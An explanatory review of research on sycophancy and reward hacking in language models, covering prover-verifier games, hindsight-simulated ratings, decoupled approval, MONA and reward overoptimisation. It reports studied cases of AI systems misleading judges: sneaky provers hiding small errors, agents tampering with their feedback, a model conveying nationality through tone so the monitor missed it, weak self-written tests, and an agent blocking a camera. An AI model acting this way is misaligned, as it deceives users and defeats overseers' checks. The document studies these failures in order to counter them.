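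In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again. This supports the first step of the causal chain, that people prefer sycophantic replies, by showing the preference in users as well as paid raters. The preference is modest, but under strong optimisation it can be enough to produce sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, since it keeps people coming back.

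OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, which shows that developers respond when sycophancy is obvious enough to draw complaints. Subtler sycophancy is less likely to draw them. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies had the most influence on the participants who rated the adviser as more objective.

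## Can a model be trained to be checkable without being trained to convince?

Developers can train a language model to write solutions that a weaker judge can check, which is different from training it to convince that judge. But the known method needs the correct answers during training, and the best evidence that it helps people comes from one experiment with school mathematics.

Researchers made checkability a training objective because people now ask language models for work they could not do themselves. Someone who can't program, for example, may have to decide whether to use a program that a model wrote. Human approval is an unreliable guide to whether such work is correct, since RLHF can make evaluators more likely to accept wrong answers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a solution legible if a reader can understand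 it well enough to spot any errors, whereas legibility in robotics is about recognising a robot's goal.

A convincing answer may still be hard to check. Suppose a reader accepts 70 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones. The 10-point gap shows how well the reader can check the answers. A more confident tone might raise both figures to 90 per cent, leaving the reader unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Writing out every step might instead raise acceptance of right answers to 80 per cent and lower acceptance of wrong ones to 30 per cent, widening the gap to 50 points.

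### The prover-verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) starts from interactive proofs, an idea in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trustworthy verifier that the answer to a question is "yes". The verifier's method is complete if some prover can always convince it when the answer is "yes", and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is "no".

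The prover-verifier game trains two neural networks, a prover and a verifier. The verifier earns reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier outputs "yes", whether or not that is correct. Because the prover is rewarded for producing one fixed belief, it has an incentive to mislead whenever the true answer is "no". The game can still produce honest communication because the verifier learns at the same time which messages to rely on.

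In one test, the players had to decide whether a small image contained a plus sign of a certain colour. The verifier could examine only part of the image, so the prover sent it coordinates. When the plus was there, the prover learned to send its position. When it wasn't, the prover sent the position of the most similar patch, and the verifier looked there and said "no".

Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still rejected at least 99 per cent of the "no" cases. For comparison, they trained another verifier with a fully cooperative prover, which earned reward only when the verifier was right. That verifier had never met a misleading message, and once the researchers optimised a prover against it, it rejected none of the "no" cases. (The paper's tables call these figures precision. But a verifier that accepts every true "yes", as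 this one did, can't have a precision of zero, so they are probably the share of "no" cases rejected, which the captions call specificity.)

The outcome also depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the verifier commits to a method before it sees the problem, and the prover then responds as well as it can, the verifier's best choice is a complete and sound method. If the prover commits first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information. This fits Kamenica and Gentzkow's result on concave rewards, since the prover's reward is the logarithm, a concave function, of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes".

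### What a second prover adds

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to school mathematics problems, where the prover has to find an answer as well as defend it. One large language model played two roles, depending on its instructions. A much smaller model was the verifier. Training went as follows:

1. The large model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program compared their final answers with the known ones.
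2. The verifier learned from these examples to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
3. The large model trained against the verifier. As the "helpful" prover, it earned reward for right solutions with high scores. As the "sneaky" prover, it earned reward for wrong solutions with high scores.
4. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's examples, trained a fresh verifier, and repeated the cycle.

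An example with invented scores shows what the sneaky prover contributes. A prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier receives the verifier's score. The helpful prover receives that score if its solution is right and −1 if it is wrong, while the sneaky prover receives the score if its solution is wrong and −1 if it is right. The verifier accepts any solution that scores above 0.5.

| Solution | Score at the start | Score after training on bluffs | Score after training on slips too |
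|---|---|---|---|
| Right, every step shown | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Right, steps missing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Wrong, a confident bluff | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wrong, one small slip | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

At the start, a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier does best by bluffing. Once the verifier has learned from those bluffs, the prover does best by writing correct solutions with every step shown, for a payoff of 0.85. It then has no incentive to write solutions with a small error, so the verifier sees few of them and keeps accepting them. The danger returns when a problem is too hard for the prover to solve correctly, because its best option is then a solution with a small error, which the verifier accepts.

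The sneaky prover gets −1 for correct solutions, so when bluffing fails, it switches to slips. The verifier then learns from these too, and the score for slips falls to 0.20. The verifier now accepts the correct solutions in the table and rejects the wrong ones, except that it still rejects the correct solution with missing steps. This gives the helpful prover an incentive to include every step.

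This only works if the verifier learns to recognise mistakes. In one version of the training, the helpful and sneaky provers developed such different styles that a very small model could tell them apart. A verifier can then score well by recognising the style, without checking any mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues got better results with a reward that penalised every solution with a below-average score, whether the helpful or the sneaky prover had written it.

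This training also defined correctness narrowly. The program compared only final answers, so a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as correct.

### The experiment with school mathematics

To find out whether the training helped people, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 paid judges to decide within 45 seconds whether each solution was correct. They collected nearly 16,000 judgements, with right and wrong solutions in equal numbers, and excluded four judges who did no better than guessing. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) summarises some of the results in words, and the findings for each prover were as follows:

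| Prover | Correctness of its answers | Accuracy of time-limited judges |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | lowest of the three that aimed to be right | high |
| Trained for correctness alone | highest | nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions |
| Helpful prover, last round | about halfway between those two | about the same as for the starting model |
| Sneaky prover | wrong by design | fell from round to round |

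The model trained only for correctness began to solve each problem in several ways within one answer. Later its solutions became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still right. Its reward did not depend on whether anyone could follow the solution.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to find. An early solution might contain several contradictory sums. In a later one, about the cost of painting some rooms, the only mistake was giving 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the solution called for four cans of paint instead of three.

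The judges' results for the sneaky prover are less reliable than the others because they come from a pilot study with ten judges. The judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline. The same pilot tested a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, with a fresh verifier after each round. That verifier also became harder to fool, but the judges' accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. The main study gives good evidence that the full game made solutions easier for people to judge, but the evidence that the sneaky role was responsible is much weaker.

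The method also needs a known answer to every training problem. This limits its use, since people most need checkable solutions when nobody knows the answer. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers will also write checkable solutions to other problems, but they used a single set of problems and did not test this. Most adults could have solved those problems themselves with more time, and the models were from the GPT-4 family, so the experiment gives little evidence about how well people could check research-level work from today's systems.

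### The cost in correctness

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy in the 2024 results at about 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suspected it was avoidable, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to the verifier.

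Kim and Lee tested that idea by dividing the work between two models. One, the solver, is trained only to get the right answer. The other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, and loses reward if it changes the answer. The game still has a sneaky role, in which the translator produces an argument for a wrong answer. Ideally, the translator also preserves the solver's mistakes, but in a form that the verifier can reject.

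Kim and Lee used small, older models and tested them on 1,024 problems. The untrained model got 9.6 per cent right and the trained solver 57.0 per cent. A prover trained in much the same way as in 2024 got only 22.3 per cent, so it kept about a quarter of the solver's gain. With the translator, accuracy was 56.9 per cent. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. They did not test human readers, so the experiment shows that a translator can preserve correctness but not that it makes the solutions easier for people to check.

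Kirchner and colleagues also warn that rewarding a model for readable reasoning may encourage it to hide its intentions. This concern became practical when automated graders accidentally scored the reasoning in some OpenAI training runs, an incident discussed in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

Evidence from more recent models is mixed on whether correctness and checkability conflict. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models. They measured how often two much weaker models could finish a problem after being shown the opening part of the reasoning. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker ones less (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate, ranked eleventh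 of the 12 for how much its reasoning helped.

The paper's summary goes further and says that the highest-performing models rank lowest on this measure. But Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1, both among the four most accurate models, ranked first and third. They wrote much more, which may have helped. Training for correctness does not seem to always make reasoning hard to follow, but it does nothing to prevent this. Roytburg and colleagues also found that three public reward models gave reasoning barely higher scores when it helped a weaker model.

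### From a model verifier to human readers

A small verifier plays the same role in training as a robot's observer model. Each stands in for a person while an optimiser raises the score it gives. The robot's observer model stayed fixed, so its errors remained, but in the prover-verifier game the sneaky prover searches for the verifier's errors and retraining corrects them.

That correction comes from known answers, though, not from readers. It teaches the verifier to judge mathematics better, but not necessarily as a person would. A verifier might learn to check steps that no human reader could follow, and training would then not reward the helpful prover for explaining them.

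The prover's solutions depended on the size of the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues got similar training behaviour with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read. With a verifier that had used about a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, the prover produced repetitive nonsense. They can't rule out that poor training settings caused both failures. Still, a designer has to choose the verifier's size by testing the results on people, much as Dragan and Srinivasa had to choose the limit on a robot's exaggeration.

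Checking by weaker models also works better in some subjects than in others. Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to flag faulty reasoning. In mathematics, the models raised fewer false alarms about reasoning that had scored well on the earlier measure (a correlation of about 0.9). On graduate-level science questions, the correlation disappeared once they controlled for length. A reader can redo a sum that appears on the page but can't confirm a fact about chemistry from the text alone. Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers either, and note that people may find different things legible.

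Following an argument is also different from checking it. In *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026), models given another model's reasoning reached the same conclusion at least 80 per cent of the time on average, on every set of questions, though some probably knew the answers already. A reader who reliably follows reasoning to its conclusion will also follow bad reasoning to a wrong one, so the paper separately measures how often reasoning corrects an error and how often corrupted reasoning causes one.

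Theorists have since extended the game but have not settled whether it applies to people. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) unify earlier versions and add new ones, which they test on a graph puzzle and on checking computer code, but their verifiers are still neural networks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead models a person who questions a finished system and may wrongly accept or reject its answer. It sets separate limits on the two errors, which a single accuracy figure would combine.

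### Do explanations help people judge answers?

Chatbots already give users explanations, so it matters whether these help people find mistakes or only increase their trust. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they knew the subjects but could rarely solve the problems. Each saw eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict. There were 25 people in each group:

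| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

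Palod and colleagues found that every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The gap was as large with the full reasoning as with the arguments for and against, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The arguments for and against stand out because people accepted the fewest wrong answers with them. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation.

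Even these differences may be due to chance. Acceptance of wrong answers was 7.3 points lower with the two-sided explanation and 3.8 points higher with the one-sided argument, but each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 points. However, Palod and colleagues cite earlier research by Bansal and colleagues, which found that explanations made people agree more with an AI system whether or not it was right.

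*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations, which raised their accuracy by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent. These averages don't show what happened when an explanation was wrong. If most explanations support the right answer, people can become more accurate simply by trusting them more.

Suppose the AI system were right 90 per cent of the time and people accepted its right and wrong answers at the rates found in Palod and colleagues' study. With no explanation, 59 per cent of their verdicts would be correct. The two-sided argument would raise this to 66 per cent and the one-sided argument to 71 per cent, even though people would accept more wrong answers with the one-sided argument. Accepting every answer would give 90 per cent. A study of a mostly reliable system can therefore make persuasion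 look like better judgement, unless the researchers report results for right and wrong answers separately.

People were also poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. In 83 per cent of cases, participants said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72 per cent for the two-sided explanation and 57 per cent for the full reasoning. They accepted 87 per cent of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36 per cent when they found it unhelpful, but their verdicts were correct less often when they found it helpful (56 per cent, compared with 67 per cent). A developer who rewarded explanations for such ratings would have favoured the one-sided argument, even though people accepted the most wrong answers with it.

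## Which changes to the reward or the feedback reduce the risk?

Several changes to training reduce the reward an agent can get by misleading people, but none rules out every way of doing so. Developers can collect ratings after people have seen the consequences, stop the agent from gaining by influencing its judge, limit how far training goes, or penalise the agent for changing people. Only delayed ratings deal directly with a single answer that looks better than it is, and they help only when the consequences reveal the fault.

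### Rating advice after its consequences

*RLHS* proposes letting raters see what an answer led to before they rate it. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, because a language model simulates the consequences. In simplified form, a customer who rates a shopping assistant before or after a purchase is estimating

before: Σ b(s | z) · U(s, a)

after: Σ P(s) · U(s, a)

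Here s is what the products are really like, z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, a is what the customer then does, and U is how much they benefit. Both sums run over every possible s. The assistant can raise the first estimate by exaggerating, because that changes the customer's belief b. It can't change P this way, because P comes from a simulator that doesn't take the conversation as input. The simulator may be wrong about the products, but its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer.

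Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. In one such case, a model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K, while a model trained with hindsight admitted that none did. With invented ratings from 1 to 5, the two replies compare as follows:

| Reply | Rating before purchase | What happens | Rating afterwards | Benefit to the customer |
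|---|---|---|---|---|
| "None of these has 8K" | 3 | Customer buys nothing | 3 | 0 |
| "This one has 8K" | 5 | Customer buys it and finds that it doesn't | 1 | −1 |

The last column follows the scale in *RLHS*, where a suitable purchase is worth up to 1, depending on the price. The false claim earns two points more than the honest reply before the purchase and two points less afterwards.

This only works if customers find out. If a share q of them discover the fault and the rest stay happy, the false claim earns 5 − 4q on average, which is more than the honest reply earns unless at least half of them notice. Most people would notice a missing feature they had asked for, but they may never learn that a food supplement did nothing. Customers may also never find out that the assistant talked them out of a good purchase. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained with a filter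 learned to discourage people in this way.

To test the method, the researchers first trained models on ratings from a larger language model, which played the customer, simulated the consequences and compared 10,000 pairs of conversations for each task. They then recruited 200 people to shop with the help of one of two models. Participants rated the assistant after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return the product.

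| Measure | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The differences in later ratings, benefit and regret were all highly significant. The early ratings were nearly the same, so a developer who relied on them could not have known which model served customers better.

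This is good evidence, but only for one easy kind of decision. The participants were choosing from an imaginary shop, cared about a single feature and learned the outcome within minutes. Those who bought nothing received no further information, so their second rating could not penalise an assistant that had wrongly talked them out of buying. The effect on sycophancy outside the shopping task was small. On a standard test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the one trained with hindsight 0.667.

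Advice about a marriage or a career is much harder to rate in this way. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer an optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being, with rewards for delayed outcomes such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. They have not tested such a mode, and they acknowledge that these outcomes may take weeks to appear, that companies rarely observe them, and that it is hard to tell which reply contributed to them. Training tends to use whatever signal is plentiful, which is usually immediate approval.

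Later ratings also still come from the user. A person who breaks off a friendship on one-sided advice may remain satisfied with the advice for years, and the friend has no say in the rating. Anderson and colleagues therefore suggest adding constraints on harm to others.

### Separating the rating from the action

An agent can also raise its ratings by interfering with the process that produces them, which researchers call tampering. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is, and might learn to turn the user into someone who gives high ratings.

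Their remedy is to have the judge rate a different action from the one the agent takes. At each step, the agent's policy π independently picks an action a, which the agent carries out, and another action k, which it only asks about. The judge's approval of k is δ(s, k), but tampering may add some amount c before the agent receives the score. Training then moves the policy, on average, by

E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)]

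The term ∇log π(k | s) is the change to the policy that would make k more likely. The equation holds because c depends on a, which the agent chose independently of k. The last expectation is always zero, so the tampering has no effect on the average update.

For example, suppose the judge gives working a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives in that step. If the agent currently does each half the time, the average scores are:

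| Action rated | Judge rates the action taken | Judge rates a separate action | Same, but tampering boosts only ratings of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 |
| Tampering | 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 |

In the middle column, tampering still raises the scores, but it raises them equally, so working keeps its one-point lead.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represented the agent's feedback score, and the agent could corrupt the score by pushing them. They compared several ways of training it:

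| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a learned tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of each action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without setting off the alarm. Approving actions one by one produced most of the improvement, because the agent then had no reason to create opportunities for tampering later. Rating a separate action removed most of the remaining tampering. The last row suggests that tampering in about 6 per cent of episodes may be accidental contact with the blocks.

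The guarantee fails when tampering favours particular actions, as in the last column of the table of scores. Uesato and colleagues call these actions self-aggrandising. For example, if an assistant convinces a user that good advice is always encouraging, it raises the ratings of encouraging answers in particular. In the table's example, if the agent tampers with probability p, tampering has an average score of 10p, so training reinforces it once p exceeds 10 per cent. Uesato and colleagues suspect their method can still help while such actions are rare, but they have not proved it.

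The agent in the experiment also received accurate approval, from a network trained on the true rewards. A person who overrates a confident answer will overrate it just as much when the agent only proposes it. A judge comparing two chatbot answers would also have to imagine how the conversation would have gone after the one the assistant didn't send.

### Ignoring the agent's influence on people

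Designers can also calculate the reward as if the agent had no influence on some part of the world. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, delicate if it is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for. For each action, designers estimate how the delicate part would have developed under some default behaviour and use that estimate to calculate the reward. The agent is still rewarded for its other effects.

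In one toy example, an agent has to fetch an ice cream. The long route earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts on the way. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and an ordinary agent pushes them into the river. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate and calculates the reward as though they had stayed on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short route.

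In a simulated recommender system, users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. Farquhar and colleagues treated these interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the service, since a company may reasonably try to earn loyalty. The users' interests then drifted more slowly, and recommendations stayed about as accurate. Some drift remained because seeing a topic still increased users' interest in it, so even random recommendations caused some drift.

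Removing the incentive to change people is therefore safe only if the agent's unintended effects on them are mostly harmless. The paper calls this condition stability. In its example of a failure, the content that most interests a user also happens to radicalise them. The designer must also estimate what would have happened otherwise, and doing this over several steps requires a simulation or extra assumptions.

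The method is even harder to apply when approval is the whole reward. A chatbot's answer earns a thumbs-up by changing what the reader believes, so if the designer ignores every effect that passes through those beliefs, little is left to reward. The same would be true of a robot rewarded for legible motion. The method works better when the agent has another task, such as finding a good product, and changing the user's opinions is only a means to a higher score.

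### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the reward for influencing later judgements. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards that may follow. A MONA agent maximises only

r(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from steps that the overseer expects to help.

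Suppose a shopping assistant can begin by asking what a customer needs, which the overseer rates 4, or by flattering them, which the overseer rates 3. Flattery also raises the customer's rating of the next reply from 3 to 5. Ordinary training favours flattery, because 3 + 5 is more than 4 + 3. With MONA, the rating of the next reply doesn't count towards the first choice, so the assistant asks about the customer's needs. But if a false claim in the next reply is rated 5 and an honest one 3, both methods favour the false claim.

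Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote a program and earned reward if it passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and its programs did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs.

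In another setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality and then made a decision using only that summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and the monitor checking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality did not affect how well the model decided.

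The third setting was a simple grid where an agent earned reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box. An agent trained with a long horizon learned to block the camera and push in a second box, while the MONA agent did not.

These tests show that short-sighted training can prevent a two-step trick even when the overseer doesn't recognise it. But they are small demonstrations, and the researchers designed them so that such tricks would increase the reward. In the programming task, they told the model to start as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

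Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent sycophancy in a single answer. The agent's reward still includes r_A, which rises when the overseer expects good results, so the agent benefits from creating that expectation. The agent may also miss good strategies that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They proposed it for more capable systems, whose tricks people can't count on noticing.

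### Should the judge see the outcome?

*RLHS* and *MONA* give nearly opposite advice about whether feedback should depend on an action's consequences. *RLHS* recommends showing people how advice turns out before they rate it, because otherwise they have to predict the outcome. *MONA* requires that approval not depend on what happens after the action, because an agent can learn to influence the outcome in ways that nobody understands.

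Farquhar and colleagues support their position with a variant of the loan task in which the reward for a summary depended on the decision that a separate, frozen model made after reading it. The agent's training was still short-sighted, but the agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because this helped the frozen model reach the decision that earned the reward.

The simulated customer in *RLHS* is in much the same position as the frozen model. The customer reads the conversation, although the simulator that produces the consequences does not, so the assistant can learn whatever phrasing steers the customer towards well-rated outcomes. This is harmless if the rating after the purchase reflects everything that matters. The reward in the loan task did not, because it was higher for decisions that relied on nationality, which the agent was supposed to ignore.

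The choice therefore seems to depend on whether people can judge outcomes better than plans. A customer can check whether a television has 8K, so it makes sense to wait for the outcome. But if an agent runs a company's computers for weeks and can alter the records people use to judge it, their judgement of its plan may be more reliable than their judgement of the outcome. If people would misjudge both, they need better information, for instance from an agent trained to produce solutions they can check, or the designer needs a model of what they believe.

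### Limiting how far training goes

If a reward is accurate only near the behaviour that developers collected data on, they can keep the model close to that behaviour. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how far a model can move from its starting behaviour before this becomes necessary. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then used the smaller models' scores to train a model or select among its answers.

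As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the original. The gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) when the researchers chose the best of n answers

R(d) = d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning

where α describes the early gain and β how quickly the gain is lost. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best answer gives the following results:

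| Distance d | Divergence | Number of answers to choose from | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers is then no better than choosing from six. The researchers proposed the formula after testing up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data they already had. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally delayed or reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing.

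Penalising distance from the original model had the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits these methods as fits those with a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

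More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the useful distance depends on the amount of data. In their model, the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the developer has M comparisons, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. If K is the largest divergence the developer allows, the average improvement can't exceed

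σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

This formula comes from two separate limits. First, a model that stays within K of the original can improve by at most σ√(2K), even with perfect information. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the developer has information only about the relevant ones among them. The best of N normally distributed values is about σ√(2 log N) above average.

With p at 1 per cent, this gives the following limits:

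| Comparisons M | Largest useful divergence K | Upper limit on improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ |

Ten times as much data thus allows only slightly more optimisation. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form fitted the results well (R² between 97 and 99 per cent). The formula describes a ceiling that levels off, which explains why further optimisation stops helping. It does not explain how much harm further optimisation does, which depends on the errors in the reward.

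Both sets of experiments used a large reward model as the judge instead of people. They therefore show how far a developer can optimise before the reward model being optimised stops predicting the judge's scores, but not how far before the judge starts making mistakes. A developer who stopped exactly at the peak of the gold score would still have maximised the judge's approval, including its approval of wrong answers.

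### When staying close is not enough

A small average change can hide a large change for a few people. Suppose training raises the probability that a model gives harmful encouragement to susceptible users from 1 to 99 per cent, and these users are 2 per cent of the total. The divergence is about 4.5 in their conversations, but can be as little as 0.09 when averaged over all users. Even choosing the better of two answers produces a divergence of 0.19. A limit on the average divergence would therefore allow the targeted behaviour that Williams and colleagues found. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also notes that small but well-aimed changes can alter behaviour substantially.

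Keeping a model close to the original also preserves the original's faults. The models that Yang and colleagues studied had acquired most of their sycophancy before preference training began, so a strong penalty for moving away would have kept it. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, even the heaviest penalty in the earlier example let the rate at which the model agreed with users' false beliefs double from 20 to 40 per cent. Correcting the reward so that it no longer favours agreement keeps the rate at 20 per cent. But the designer then has to recognise when a user's belief is false, or the model will also learn to contradict people who are right.

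Developers need evidence other than the score to set the limit on training, as with Dragan and Srinivasa's trust region for robots. Viewers helped provide that evidence for robots, because extreme movements made them suspicious. But readers may like an over-optimised answer more, so developers can't tell from their approval that training has gone too far. They have to check a sample of answers against the facts.

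### Penalising changes in people

A more direct approach is to predict how a system will change people and subtract a penalty for unwanted changes from its reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) applies this to recommender systems, which choose what people see online. Its method uses data on users' behaviour to model how their preferences develop, then predicts how a new recommender would change those preferences before it is released. The designer defines which changes count as safe, for instance those that would also happen with random recommendations, and penalises the rest.

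In simulations, recommenders trained with the penalty stayed significantly closer to the safe changes, and the predicted effects agreed well with the simulated ones. But nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method infers them from choices, using an assumed model of how people choose. Researchers can test only whether that model predicts behaviour. If the method wrongly treats a habit as a preference, the penalty will protect that habit from change.

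Even with perfect measurements, the designer would have to decide which changes are bad. Suppose one user's rating of gossip rises from 2 to 9 out of 10 after a month of being shown it, and another user's rating of piano practice rises from 2 to 9 after a month of lessons. Most people would worry about the first change and welcome the second, but a rule based only on these ratings can't tell them apart. It would reject both changes if it judged them by the users' original preferences, and accept both if it used the later ones.

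*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines this difficulty formally. It replaces the single reward function of an ordinary decision process with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ represents the person's current preferences and the AI system's actions can change θ. The paper compares eight natural definitions of acting in the person's interest. All eight either risk permitting undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. For example, a system that acted only when the person would approve both before and after their preferences changed could not recommend the piano lessons.

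A penalty on how much a chatbot changes users' opinions would treat correcting a dangerous belief about a medicine the same as spreading it. The designer could exempt changes towards the truth where someone can establish the facts, but many political and personal questions have no agreed answer.

Asking users in advance what kind of influence they want avoids some of this risk. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people choose between an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks a problem through with them, and one that challenges them. The assistant would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could overrule it. A user who chooses to be challenged has agreed to a certain kind of pressure, much as the piano student agreed to lessons. The choice is weaker evidence of consent if the assistant has already influenced the user's preferences.
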